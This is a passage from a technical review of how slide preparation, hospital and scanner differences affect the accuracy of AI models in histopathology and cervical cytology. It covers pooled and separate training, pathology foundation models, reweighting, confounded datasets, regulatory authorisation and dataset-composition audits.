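All of these slides were paraffin sections, so the experiment varies the hospital but not the preparation. Siena comes closest to differing in preparation, because its samples were tissue microarrays (small cores of tumour arranged on a shared slide), while the pool contained only full sections. The pooled model's AUC at Siena was just 0.018 below the local model's.

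Evidence on pooling cell preparations is weaker. In *Robust Cell-Level Classification for Liquid-Based Cervical Cytology Using Deep Transfer Learning*, Coskun, Akuner and Kaplanoglu (2026) combined three public collections with cells from 416 of their own slides (198 ThinPrep and 218 SurePath). The largest public collection, CRIC, consists of conventional smears. The pooled model was 91% accurate, and they conclude that adding their own slides made it more robust.

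The figures don't support that conclusion. A model trained only on the public collections was 94% accurate, but it was tested only on public cells, so the two scores aren't comparable. Only 55 of the 1,123 cells in the pooled test came from the ThinPrep and SurePath slides. Misclassifying all 55 would lower accuracy by less than five percentage points. Coskun and colleagues don't report results separately for each preparation.

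The model could also have learned to use a cell's source collection as a clue to its diagnosis. CRIC supplied normal and high-grade cells, while the other two public collections supplied low-grade and borderline ones. The model classified 10% of high-grade cells as normal but only 1% as low-grade, although low-grade is the closer diagnosis. A model that identified the collection and then chose between its two diagnoses would make the same kind of mistake.

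### Foundation models on unfamiliar slides

A foundation model may be trained on a million slides with a great variety of stains, scanners and tissue. A small classifier built on its features might therefore seem likely to work anywhere, regardless of the classifier's own training mix.

Gustafsson and Rantalainen tested this on prostate biopsies from two hospitals, Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. They kept eleven pathology foundation models fixed and trained only the final part, which turns the models' features into a cancer grade from 0 to 5. They measured agreement with the pathologists using quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises an error of two grades four times as heavily as an error of one.

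With UNI, a widely used foundation model, kappa was 0.888 when the training and test sets both included slides from the two hospitals, Radboud and Karolinska. It fell to 0.247 when the classifier was trained on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides. Every other foundation model tested also lost a lot of accuracy.

The hospitals had different mixes of grades, but giving them the same mix reduced the loss only slightly. A method that needs no training, and grades a slide from the five most similar training slides, also failed. So the problem lies partly in the foundation models' features, not just in the classifiers built on them. Newer versions of three models, pretrained on at least twice as many slides, were only slightly better across hospitals, if at all.

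This experiment refutes the general claim that later training data doesn't matter if the foundation model is large enough. It can't measure the effect of freezing, though, because it compared biopsies from two hospitals.

### How much of the minority is enough

In the same study, Gustafsson and Rantalainen built training sets of 4,000 slides, of which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% came from Karolinska, and tested the resulting classifiers on 1,000 other Karolinska slides. Accuracy rose steeply once the training set included some Karolinska slides, and soon came close to the level reached with Karolinska slides alone. Adding more Radboud slides improved accuracy at Radboud but not at Karolinska.

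Because the features separate the two hospitals clearly, the classifier can probably learn a second rule for Karolinska from a few labelled examples without changing the rule for Radboud. The number of Karolinska examples may matter more than their share of the training set, since 1% is 40 slides in a set of 4,000 but only two in a set of 200.

Gustafsson and Rantalainen point out that the improvement may not extend to a third hospital, because the added slides and the test slides came from the same place. They also didn't test the mixed classifiers on Radboud slides, so it is unknown whether mixing reduced accuracy for the majority.

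Nobody seems to have published a curve like this for preparation type, with the share of frozen slides going from 0% to 100% and accuracy measured on both frozen and paraffin sections. The closest experiment, by Kim and colleagues, suggests that the first few frozen slides help far more than later ones, at least within one hospital. But the team trained its networks on paraffin first and frozen second, so training never minimized an average error over both preparations at once. The team also didn't retest the final networks on paraffin.

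A proper experiment would need two versions. One would replace paraffin slides with frozen slides, keeping the total fixed, as in the prostate experiment. The other would add frozen slides to a fixed number of paraffin slides. If accuracy on paraffin slides fell only in the first version, the cause would be the missing paraffin slides, not the frozen ones.

### A foundation model for frozen sections

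Changing the mix during pretraining takes more resources. To make CRISP, Zhao and colleagues took Virchow2, which Gustafsson and Rantalainen report was trained on 3.1 million slides, and continued its pretraining on 81,667 frozen slides. About 80% of these came from three hospitals in southern China and the rest from the American archive.

They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the network's original settings unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. The corrections contained 2 million numbers, compared with 633 million in the full model.

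They then compared CRISP with five general pathology models on 21 tasks that involved telling benign from malignant frozen tissue. For every model, they trained a new aggregator on frozen slides from their own hospital.

| Foundation model | Mean AUC | Mean specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 0.970 | 0.718 |
| Virchow2 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| UNI | 0.947 | 0.591 |
| Virchow | 0.944 | 0.565 |
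| CONCH | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| CHIEF | 0.897 | 0.431 |

Four of the five general models had AUCs above 0.94, so features learned mostly from paraffin are clearly useful on frozen tissue once the aggregator has been trained on frozen slides. Pretraining on frozen tissue still helped, and it helped more at other hospitals than at the home hospital. On the seven tasks at the home hospital, the mean AUC calculated from the published results was 0.976 for CRISP and 0.971 for Virchow2. On the 14 tasks at other hospitals, the means were 0.967 and 0.944.

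Familiarity with frozen tissue may not fully explain CRISP's advantage. The slides at every hospital came from frozen tissue, so if familiarity were the only cause, CRISP should have brought a similar benefit at home. Scores at home had less room to improve, but the gain was smaller even allowing for that. CRISP removed about a fifth of Virchow2's shortfall from a perfect AUC at home and about two fifths elsewhere. Part of the benefit may come from learning how laboratories in the region prepare and stain slides, since the test hospitals were in the same province as the three that supplied most of the pretraining slides.

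Zhao and colleagues could have included a control in which Virchow2 received the same amount of extra pretraining on paraffin slides from the same hospitals. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from frozen slides, local slides or more training of any kind.

Pretraining on frozen tissue also didn't guarantee a good cut-off. When the task was to recognise lymphoma in frozen brain tissue at an outside hospital, CRISP had the highest AUC, 0.987, but the lowest accuracy of any model except CHIEF. Its F1 was 0.489, against 0.606 for Virchow2 and 0.833 for CONCH. The published figures imply that it found about 22 lymphomas and raised about 44 false alarms. CRISP ranked the slides very well, but the cut-off from its home hospital was too low for the outside hospital.

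### Variety or volume

A laboratory building a foundation model can use more tiles from the same slides or fewer tiles from more varied slides. *Diversity Over Scale* (2025) argues for variety. It introduces Athena, which the German company Paicon trained on 115 million tiles from about 282,000 slides. The slides came from 24 countries and eight kinds of scanner. Paicon took only about 410 tiles from a typical slide, and up to four times as many per slide from countries with few slides.

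The best evidence for this argument is a comparison between Athena and Midnight-12, which has the same architecture and also started from training on everyday photographs. Midnight-12 was trained on 384 million tiles but only 12,000 slides. Athena scored higher on all 11 slide-level test sets, which covered breast, colorectal and lymph-node slides. The two models had different training data and procedures, so the number of slides isn't the only possible reason for Athena's higher scores.

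UNI's results are harder to fit into this account. UNI was trained on about 100,000 slides, roughly a third as many as Athena, and its network is smaller. Yet it had higher AUCs than Athena on all three test sets for microsatellite instability, although the text of *Diversity Over Scale* describes the opposite result. UNI also did better on lymph-node metastases and on distinguishing two types of breast cancer. However, its training used each tile several times, for a total of 384 million tile views against Athena's 115 million, so Athena's training may still have been more efficient.

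None of these comparisons holds the number of tiles fixed while changing only the variety of slides. The developers acknowledge that they have no measure of variety and don't know which kind matters most. They also don't break the slides down by preparation type, and a collection from 24 countries could still be almost entirely paraffin sections, so Athena can't show whether a varied pretraining set needs frozen sections.

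### Oversampling, reweighting and worst-group training

Laboratories that can't get more slides of the rarer type can give more weight to the ones they have. Suppose a training set has 900 paraffin slides and 100 frozen ones. Oversampling shows each frozen slide to the network nine times as often. Reweighting shows it once but multiplies its error by nine. On average the two have the same effect, and the network learns as if half its slides were frozen. Undersampling achieves the same balance by discarding 800 paraffin slides.

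Extra weight doesn't create new information. For a weighted average, the effective number of slides is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where *w* is the weight of each slide. Here that gives 1,800² ÷ 9,000, or 360. The weighted average error is as uncertain as one from 360 equally weighted slides, which is worse than 1,000 but better than the 200 that undersampling leaves. A network can also memorise the repeated slides. If it already gets every training slide right, there is little error left for the weights to multiply.

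Worst-group training has a different aim. Instead of minimising an average, it minimises the error on whichever group has the highest error:

min over models of max(R_A, R_B)

In practice, the algorithm tracks the error on each preparation during training and keeps raising the weight of the worse one. Equal weights and worst-group training can lead to very different models. Take the invented case in which B is the easier preparation but its measurements are one unit higher, and 90% of the training cells are A:

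| Training aim | Cut-off | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 1.17 | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Equal weight for A and B | 1.69 | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest worst-group error | 1.22 | 16.5% | 16.5% |

Equal weighting raises the cut-off too far here. B's errors fall quickly as the cut-off rises, so B improves greatly but A gets much worse. Worst-group training stops raising the cut-off once the two groups' error rates are equal. But if frozen slides are harder whatever the model does, or their labels contain more mistakes, the algorithm will keep reducing accuracy on paraffin slides to try to fix errors it can't remove.

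Athena's developers balanced their training data by country, Zhao and colleagues by hospital, and Muti and colleagues by diagnosis. None of them reports results with and without the balancing, and none balanced by preparation type. There is no good evidence yet on whether reweighting or worst-group training narrows the accuracy gap between frozen and paraffin sections.

### One mixed model or one for each preparation

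A laboratory knows how it made each slide, so it could send frozen sections to one model and paraffin sections to another. Separate models avoid any compromise between the two preparations, but each has fewer slides to learn from. The evidence doesn't settle whether they work better than a single model trained on both. In the Nagoya experiment on ThinPrep and SurePath, the mixed model was slightly less accurate than the two matched ones. In the prostate experiment by Flannery and colleagues, the mixed model raised far more false alarms on biopsies than the model trained on biopsies alone.

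Mixing slides from different hospitals may reduce performance less when classifiers use foundation models. When Gustafsson and Rantalainen trained one classifier on slides from both hospitals, it did about as well as separate classifiers for each. The mixed classifier's score could be slightly inflated, because low grades were much more common at Karolinska and recognising the hospital would help the classifier guess the grade. Still, there was no sign of the large loss in performance that Flannery and colleagues saw with networks trained from a smaller base.

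Some options also fall between fully mixed and fully separate training. Fine-tuning a paraffin model on frozen slides, as Kim and colleagues did, gives a separate model for frozen sections that still benefits from paraffin data. CRISP's small correction could work similarly. It leaves the original Virchow2 settings intact, so a hospital could switch it on for frozen sections and off for paraffin. Zhao and colleagues tested CRISP only on frozen tissue, so it is unknown whether the correction would need to be switched off for paraffin slides.

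The simplest compromise is to train one model on a mix of preparations and set a separate cut-off for each. This needs only enough diagnosed slides of each preparation to set the cut-offs, and it would correct errors like CRISP's false alarms for lymphoma. It would not help where the model ranks the slides badly.

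## Observation across hospitals and products in use

When a model does worse at a new hospital, sample preparation is rarely the only thing that has changed. Comparisons of human readers have the same problem. In the PALMS study, *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, readers of ordinary Pap slides detected 84.7% of moderate or worse precancers with ThinPrep, 63.5% with conventional smears and 58.5% with SurePath. But in the Dutch screening data, SurePath led to slightly more detections than conventional smears. The PALMS researchers didn't set out to compare preparations, and each method involved a different group of women, so much of the gap may be due to the laboratories and their patients.

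Gaps like these also affect how accurate a model appears. If pathologists' readings serve as the correct answers, a lesion that the model finds but the pathologists missed counts as a false positive. A model could therefore seem less specific on one preparation only because the people who labelled those slides missed more lesions.

### Normal tissue in The Cancer Genome Atlas

In the public archive used in most of the tissue experiments, slide preparation is correlated with diagnosis. In *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI*, Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) count 512 paraffin slides and 1,100 frozen ones in the archive's lung squamous carcinoma collection. Of the frozen slides, 753 contain tumour and 347 are normal. Afonso and colleagues say the archive lacks paraffin slides of purely healthy tissue, so this illustration sets the number of such slides to zero.

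| Illustration | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraffin | 512 | 0 |
| Frozen | 753 | 347 |

Suppose a team uses paraffin slides for tumours, because they are clearer, and frozen slides for normal tissue, because no others are available. A model could then classify all 859 slides correctly by detecting ice-crystal holes. It would also score 100% on test slides drawn from the same mix. But it would classify every frozen tumour section examined during an operation as normal, and every healthy paraffin section in routine diagnosis as cancer.

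Using all 1,612 slides weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. A model that scored every paraffin slide 1 and every frozen slide 0 would have an AUC of 0.70, because about 40% of the tumour slides would rank above all the normal ones and the rest would tie with them.

Afonso and colleagues avoided the problem by using only frozen slides for tumour detection, with equal numbers of tumour and normal slides, so their models couldn't use the preparation method to tell the two apart. Their best model had an AUC of 0.97, but they didn't test it on paraffin slides, so its accuracy there is unknown. Jang and colleagues instead outlined the normal areas on paraffin slides that also contained tumour, but this takes a pathologist's time.

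### Hospital signatures

Slides in the archive also carry traces of the hospital that sent them. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital from slides of six cancers. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for lung squamous carcinoma to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network that used the patients' clinical details instead of their slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the networks' accuracy. The networks could still identify the hospital after the slides were recoloured, with an AUC above 0.85 for every cancer, probably because recolouring barely changed the differences in texture.

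Howard and colleagues list freezing, formalin fixation, staining, scanning and the patients themselves among the possible causes of hospital signatures. They didn't measure how much each contributes, but they simulated a signature using 69 breast cancer patients from one hospital. They chose 23 of them to represent a second hospital and added an artificial staining flaw to those patients' slides. A network identified the 23 patients perfectly, and converting the images to greyscale lowered the AUC only to 0.934. A purely technical difference can therefore produce a signature as strong as the real ones, although this experiment tested staining, not freezing.

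A signature becomes a shortcut when hospitals differ in the outcome that a model is trained to predict. Christiana Healthcare was the easiest hospital to recognise from its breast cancer slides, and one of only two where most of the patients' cancers progressed within three years. A model could predict a poor outcome for those patients just by recognising the hospital.

The usual test on a single dataset wouldn't reveal this. In threefold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three parts, train the model on two and test it on the third, and repeat until they have tested it on each part. If they divide the patients at random, most hospitals have patients in both the training and test sets. Howard and colleagues instead kept all of a hospital's patients in the same part. Keeping hospitals whole can leave one part with most of the positive cases, so they used quadratic programming,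 an optimisation method, to find the most even grouping. For 32 of the 58 features they studied, such as mutations and tumour stage, the balance was as good as in an ordinary split.

Testing models on slides from hospitals that were not in their training data lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 in the worst case. Models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted under ordinary cross-validation. Some of the drop may not come from shortcuts, since slides from an unfamiliar hospital can be harder for any model. The lower score is still a better guide to how a model would perform at a hospital it hasn't seen.

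This remedy wouldn't detect the shortcut in the two-by-two table. If normal tissue is frozen at every hospital, the test hospitals have the same link between preparation and diagnosis as the training hospitals, and a model that looks for ice-crystal holes would still score 100%. Detecting the shortcut requires test slides without this link, such as frozen tumours and healthy tissue embedded in paraffin.

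### When the unfamiliar hospital has better slides

A model can also do better on another hospital's slides than on slides from the hospital it was trained on. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* (2022) compared two hospitals that had contributed ovarian cancer slides to the archive. Pathologists rated hospital A's slides as generally better than hospital B's. The researchers trained networks to tell cancerous tiles from non-cancerous ones and also tested them on slides from a third hospital, in Frankfurt. The table gives median accuracies.

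| Training slides | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 96.2% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Hospital B | 95.3% | 92.4% | 89.7% |

In this crossed design, accuracy averaged over the two sets of networks was 8.5 points higher on A's slides than on B's, and a mismatch between training and test hospital lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Networks trained on B did 2.9 points better on A, because the ease of A's slides outweighed the mismatch. Networks trained on A did 14 points worse on B, where the slides were harder and the hospital was also mismatched.

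A minority preparation could likewise have higher accuracy if its images are easier to classify. The ovarian slides are not direct evidence of this, because they were all paraffin sections. But the pattern remained after the researchers evened out the colours, so staining doesn't explain it.

The quality ratings are imprecise. One pathologist rated 46 of the 101 archive slides good, while another rated 69 good. The ratings also took account of dead tissue and a shortage of living tumour, so some low-rated slides may have been well made but from difficult cases. Still, quality seems to matter within a single hospital. At hospital B, which had slides of all three grades, networks did better on the good and medium slides than on the poor ones.

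Networks trained on B's poorer slides were less than one point worse on A's slides than networks trained on A itself. The researchers also deliberately mislabelled some of A's training tiles. With up to 15% of the labels wrong, groups of networks voting together became about 7 points more accurate on B and lost less than 2 points on A. Networks trained on A's clean slides had probably fitted them too closely. Removing the tiles that two automatic quality-control programs rejected didn't change accuracy on A or B.

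### Cervical screening in several hospitals

Recent cervical screening studies are much larger, but few report results separately for each preparation. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) describes a model trained on slides from 17,397 women and tested on 10,826 further cases. In community screening, the model was more sensitive than senior cytopathologists (0.878 against 0.854) but less specific (0.831 against 0.901). The abstract calls its performance robust across nine hospitals but does not give results for each preparation. This is good evidence that the model can handle a change in preparation only if the hospitals used different liquid-based systems.

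ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) summarises a randomised crossover trial in China that leaves the same question open. Four non-expert cytopathologists read slides from 1,920 women at four centres, with and without AI. Sensitivity was 85.7% with AI and 71.3% without, and specificity was similar. Because the readers saw the same slides both times, differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the gain. But the summary describes the slides only as liquid-based cytology, without naming the preparation system.

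The Japanese depth-imaging study by Nitta and colleagues reported SurePath and ThinPrep results separately and found similar AUCs. A larger comparison may come from the American company Techcyte, which has registered a trial of its SureView system with a planned 4,596 patients and a target of equal numbers of ThinPrep and SurePath slides. Each slide gets both an AI-assisted and a manual reading, so researchers could measure how much the AI improves on manual reading for each preparation. This would account for one preparation being harder for people to read. The two sets of slides could still differ in the women and laboratories they came from.

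### A specificity of 12%

Sultana and colleagues mention a commercial cervical screening system whose specificity was claimed to be at least 63.5% but was 12% in independent validation. At 12%, it would wrongly flag 880 of every 1,000 healthy women, instead of at most 365. Sultana and colleagues take the case from a 2025 review by Chong and Bychkov, *Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Solutions for Gynaecologic Cytology Screening*, and say the review attributes the drop partly to differences in preparation, scanner and staining. They don't name the product or the validation study, and the review's abstract doesn't mention the case, so it is unclear which preparation the validation used and whether it measured specificity in the same way as the vendor.

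Preparation could explain anything from none of the drop in specificity to nearly all of it. If healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, a new preparation that raised every score by one standard deviation would lower specificity from 63.5% to about 26%. A rise of 1.5 standard deviations would lower it to 12%. In either case, raising the cut-off by the same amount would restore the original specificity.

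Specificity can also be this low without any change in sample preparation. *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence* tested the AICyte system on ThinPrep slides. Working alone, AICyte had a sensitivity of 99.30% and a specificity of 9.87% for moderate or worse precancer. Specificity was 16.19% for pathologists using AICyte and 6.77% for the comparison method. These figures probably come from women who went on to have a biopsy, most of whom had abnormal slides to begin with, because no laboratory could run a screening programme that flagged more than 80% of healthy women.

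In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women without precancer, a system correctly clears 900 and wrongly flags 100, so its specificity is 90%. Doctors then take biopsies from 90 of the flagged women and 10 of the others. Among the 100 women with biopsies, the system was right about only 10, so its specificity appears to be 10%. If the vendor counted all women without precancer and the independent validation counted only those with biopsies, specificity could have fallen sharply even with identical slides.

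The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence about preparation. Measuring preparation's contribution would require a split-sample test like the Nagoya one, with the same software and cut-off for both halves.

### What regulators authorise

Regulators often deal with the problem by limiting the slides that a product may read. Hologic makes both ThinPrep and the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which scans Pap slides and picks out suspicious cells for a person to review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2024 for ThinPrep Pap slides. The instructions from Hologic (2024) also require laboratories to prepare the slides on one of three named ThinPrep processors, stain them with ThinPrep stain and scan them on Hologic's own imager.

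FDA's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* describes a study of 1,994 slides, all ThinPrep, at four sites. Sensitivity for high-grade lesions or worse was 81.5% with Genius and 74.0% without it, while specificity fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. False alarms nearly doubled, from 28 to 52 per 1,000 women without such lesions. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the system on another 319 cases, also all ThinPrep. A laboratory that uses SurePath can't determine from these results how accurate Genius would be on its slides.

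*Digital cytology part 2* (Kim, Sundling and colleagues, 2024), a review by an American Society of Cytopathology task force, describes similar restrictions in older systems. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, reads ThinPrep slides, and the FocalPoint GS system, approved in 2008, reads SurePath slides. The review also lists seven newer products that work from whole-slide images.

| Product | Preparations listed | Approval listed by the task force |
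|---|---|---|
| Genius | ThinPrep | CE mark |
| CytoProcessor | ThinPrep, SurePath | CE mark |
| BestCyte | BestPrep, other liquid-based | CE mark |
| Landing Med | Liquid-based | CE mark, NMPA |
| KFBIO | Liquid-based | NMPA |
| Techcyte | ThinPrep, SurePath | CE mark |
| CytoSIA | ThinPrep, SurePath | None |

None of the seven products is listed for conventional smears, which remain common in poorer countries. Landing Med and KFBIO are listed for liquid-based cytology with no preparation system named, although the Nagoya experiments found that changing the preparation system, or even the preservative, can reduce accuracy. A laboratory buying such a product would need to ask which systems the vendor tested. In the United States, Genius is the only one of the new systems with FDA clearance, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a review from May 2026.

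Tissue products can have similar limits. Paige Prostate, which in 2021 became the first AI product the FDA authorised for detecting cancer on tissue slides, covers prostate needle biopsies prepared as paraffin sections and stained with H&E. A hospital that used it on frozen sections would be going beyond both the authorisation and the evidence behind it.

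## Audits of what datasets contain

Researchers can check a model separately on each preparation only if somebody recorded how each slide was made. Sultana and colleagues examined how often this is recorded in cervical cytology. They collected 28 datasets that AI researchers had described between 2005 and 2025, finding most of them through three earlier reviews. Two reviewers independently checked each dataset's original publication for 16 details: three about sample preparation, seven about digitisation and six about labelling.

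On average, the publications gave 11.4 of the 16 details, or 71.2%. Of the 28 publications, 24 stated the preparation type, a higher share than for most details. Eight datasets contained conventional smears, five ThinPrep slides, one SurePath slides, seven other liquid-based slides and three a mixture. The four with no stated preparation type include SIPaKMeD, one of the most widely used collections in the field.

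The SurePath dataset is probably the collection of 963 images on which the Brown team trained its eight models. Sultana and colleagues record its stain as haematoxylin and eosin, but laboratories normally use a Papanicolaou stain for cervical slides. If that is right, the move to ThinPrep changed the stain as well as the preparation, and even less of the Brown models' drop in performance can be attributed to preparation.

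Of the 28 publications, 21 mention staining but only two describe it in detail. The other 19 just name the stain, and "Papanicolaou" covers several recipes that give different colours. Only 13 of the 28 report the number of patients, so for the rest a reader can't tell whether 1,000 images came from 1,000 women or 50. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Liu and others tried to explain why accuracy differed between studies of cervical AI, but they couldn't test preparation type because too few of the studies reported it consistently.

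Some counts in the review don't add up to 28. The text lists 13 public, 10 private and 4 mixed datasets, a total of 27, but the table marks 14 as public. The counts for how fully publications describe the preparation procedure add up to 25, and the counts for agreement between labellers add up to 23. The counts for preparation type are consistent, and the errors are too small to change the overall findings. A bigger limitation is that the review covers only what teams published, and some may have recorded more than they reported.

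### The PRECY-AI checklist

Sultana and colleagues propose a 16-item checklist, PRECY-AI, for researchers to complete when they describe a cervical dataset. Eleven items are essential and five are recommended, and most can be answered in a sentence. The first item is the preparation type, with the share of each type if the dataset is mixed. Others cover the stain recipe, scanner, magnification, focal planes, labellers, number of patients and number of images per diagnosis.

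The choice of essential items doesn't follow the stated rule, which is that fewer than 75% of datasets report the item and strong evidence shows that it affects models. At least 75% of datasets report six of the eleven essential items, including preparation type at 85.7%. Preparation type still belongs on the list, given the Nagoya results, so the rule probably needs changing.

More seriously, no checklist item covers how preparation relates to diagnosis. Suppose a dataset has 500 ThinPrep slides and 500 smears, and 500 of the slides are abnormal. Its creators would fill in the checklist the same way whether half the slides of each type were abnormal or every abnormal slide was ThinPrep. In the second case, a model could classify every slide in the dataset correctly just by recognizing how it was prepared.

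### Recovering missing labels

A composition audit counts the slides in a dataset by preparation, source and diagnosis, and reports accuracy separately for each group. The first step is to find out how each slide was prepared. Laboratory records are the obvious source, but they can be wrong, and public datasets may not include them.

Software can sometimes label slides as frozen or paraffin sections. Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, trained a model to do this using thumbnails, the small preview images that scanners usually take before the full scan. The 1,200 training slides came from the Technical University of Munich.

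| Test slides | Scanner make | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica | 89% | 0.94 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | Leica | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH | 50% | 0.72 |

At the last two hospitals, the model was no more accurate than methods that ignore the images. Half the Regensburg slides were frozen, so guessing would also get 50%, and calling every Augsburg slide paraffin would get 56%. The AUC of 0.72 means the model still ranked slides better than chance, so a misplaced cut-off is part of the problem. But if the scores for frozen and paraffin slides followed bell curves of equal spread, even the best cut-off would raise accuracy only to about 66%.

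Thaeter and colleagues blame the change of scanner. The result on the archive supports this, since its slides came from many laboratories but were digitised on a Leica scanner. At Augsburg and Regensburg, though, both the laboratory and the scanner changed.

A related model recognises stains as well. Thaeter, Grashei and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Special Stain Classification*, sorted slides into 16 classes, made up of 14 special stains, H&E paraffin sections and H&E frozen sections. While collecting the slides, they found several wrong labels in their archive, including an H&E slide recorded as Ziehl-Neelsen, a stain for tuberculosis bacteria. On Munich slides, the average F1 across classes was 0.897 using thumbnails and 0.941 using full-resolution tiles. On The Cancer Genome Atlas, which has only the two H&E classes, thumbnails did better, with an F1 weighted by class size of 0.843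 against 0.807 for tiles. Thumbnails probably helped there by hiding fine details peculiar to one laboratory, much as a lower magnification helped Coudray's lung model at a new hospital.

A version trained only to separate frozen from paraffin slides had an AUC of 0.974 on the archive, compared with 0.88 for the earlier model. It hasn't been tested on the Augsburg and Regensburg slides, so its performance on other makes of scanner is unknown.

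Both thumbnail models are fast. The first takes 21 milliseconds per slide, while an older method by Dan and others, which reads thousands of full-resolution tiles and is 98.91% accurate, takes at least 10 seconds. Speed matters when a laboratory wants to catch errors before scanning, but much less for an audit, because 10,000 slides take only 28 hours even at 10 seconds each.

A fairly good detector can still spoil an audit when one preparation is rare. If a dataset has 950 paraffin slides and 50 frozen ones, a detector that is right 89% of the time on each type will label about 45 of the frozen slides and 105 of the paraffin slides as frozen. Only 30% of the "frozen" group is then really frozen, so a diagnostic model's accuracy on that group mostly reflects its accuracy on paraffin. Somebody should therefore check the 150 flagged slides, which is much less work than checking all 1,000, although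 it misses the five or six frozen slides that the detector labeled as paraffin.

### Counting slides and scoring each group

The second step is to cross-tabulate preparation with hospital, scanner and diagnosis. *From slides to AI-ready maps* (2025) proposes standard layers of description that would make this easier. One layer records where a slide came from, and software fills in others, such as the tissue types present. Researchers can use these layers to search an archive and assemble balanced datasets. Empty cells in the table are the main thing to look for. If every frozen slide came from one hospital that contributed no paraffin slides, for example, preparation and hospital are completely confounded.

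The third step is to report accuracy for each preparation, with an interval. In this invented test set, 40% of the slides in each group have cancer:

| Group | Cancers found | Benign slides cleared | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraffin, 950 slides | 361 of 380 (95%) | 541 of 570 (95%) | 94.9% (93–96%) |
| Frozen, 50 slides | 12 of 20 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 78.0% (65–87%) |
| All 1,000 slides | 373 of 400 (93%) | 568 of 600 (95%) | 94.1% (92–95%) |

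The model misses 8 of the 20 cancers on frozen slides, but its overall accuracy is less than one percentage point below its accuracy on paraffin slides. Even if it had misclassified every frozen slide, its overall accuracy would be 90.2%.

Fifty slides also give less information than they seem to, because sensitivity depends only on the 20 with cancer. The 95% interval around the 60% sensitivity on frozen slides runs from 39% to 78%, so the model could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of the cancers on them. The interval for paraffin slides is 92–97%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

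With so few positives, an audit could miss a smaller gap. If the true sensitivity on frozen slides were 80%, about one in five samples of 20 cancers would still show a sensitivity of 90% or higher. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 90% takes about 140 frozen cancers, seven times as many as in the example. Several slides from the same patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, which is one reason to report the number of patients.

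Some studies report results separately for each preparation method. *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.881 on paraffin sections and 0.892 on frozen sections for its main task, classifying gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Predictions of molecular markers were slightly worse on frozen sections. The paper attributes this to better-preserved tissue in paraffin, but that wouldn't explain why tumour classification was no worse on frozen sections.

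### Comparing like cases

A model's accuracy can differ between two groups because the disease is more common in one of them. For this reason, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an audit of chest X-rays, reports how common the disease is in each group. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of cancers and 95% of benign slides, whether the slides are paraffin or frozen. If 10% of paraffin slides and 60% of frozen slides have cancer, its accuracy is 93.5% on paraffin and 86% on frozen. The difference comes from the mix of diagnoses.

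Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately solves that problem, but the comparison can still mislead because some cancers are harder to find than others. Suppose the model finds 98% of large tumours and 70% of small ones in either preparation. If 80% of the paraffin cancers are large but only 30% of the frozen ones are, its sensitivity will be 92% on paraffin and 78% on frozen. Comparing tumours of similar size, or reweighting both groups to the same mix of sizes, corrects for this. Each split leaves fewer slides per group, though, and the 20 frozen cancers in the earlier example would hardly be enough even for a split by size.

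### Testing what the features reveal

Auditors can also train a small classifier to predict the preparation from the diagnostic model's features. If it can't, the diagnostic model probably isn't using preparation as a shortcut. The classifier's score should be balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each preparation, so that always predicting "paraffin" scores 50%, however rare frozen slides are.

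Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, ran tests of this kind with whole networks instead of fixed features. They used 427 melanoma slides from five German institutions and kept training short so that the networks would pick up only prominent differences. The networks identified a slide's institution with a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, even though all the slides in that test had been digitised on the same kind of scanner. On slides that the team had scanned on two machines, the networks identified the scanner with a balanced accuracy of 100%. Balanced accuracy for the year of preparation ranged from 56.1% to 83.5%, depending on the institution and the years compared, possibly because a laboratory's methods change abruptly in some years and hardly at all in others.

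These scores are easy to overinterpret. *Towards Trustworthy Biological Alignment in TabPFN-Probed Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which predicts molecular measurements from tissue images, points out that a high score shows the information is accessible in the features, but not where it comes from. A classifier that separates frozen from paraffin slides might instead be recognising the hospitals that made them. An auditor can check this by repeating the test on slides from one hospital that prepares both types, all scanned on the same scanner.

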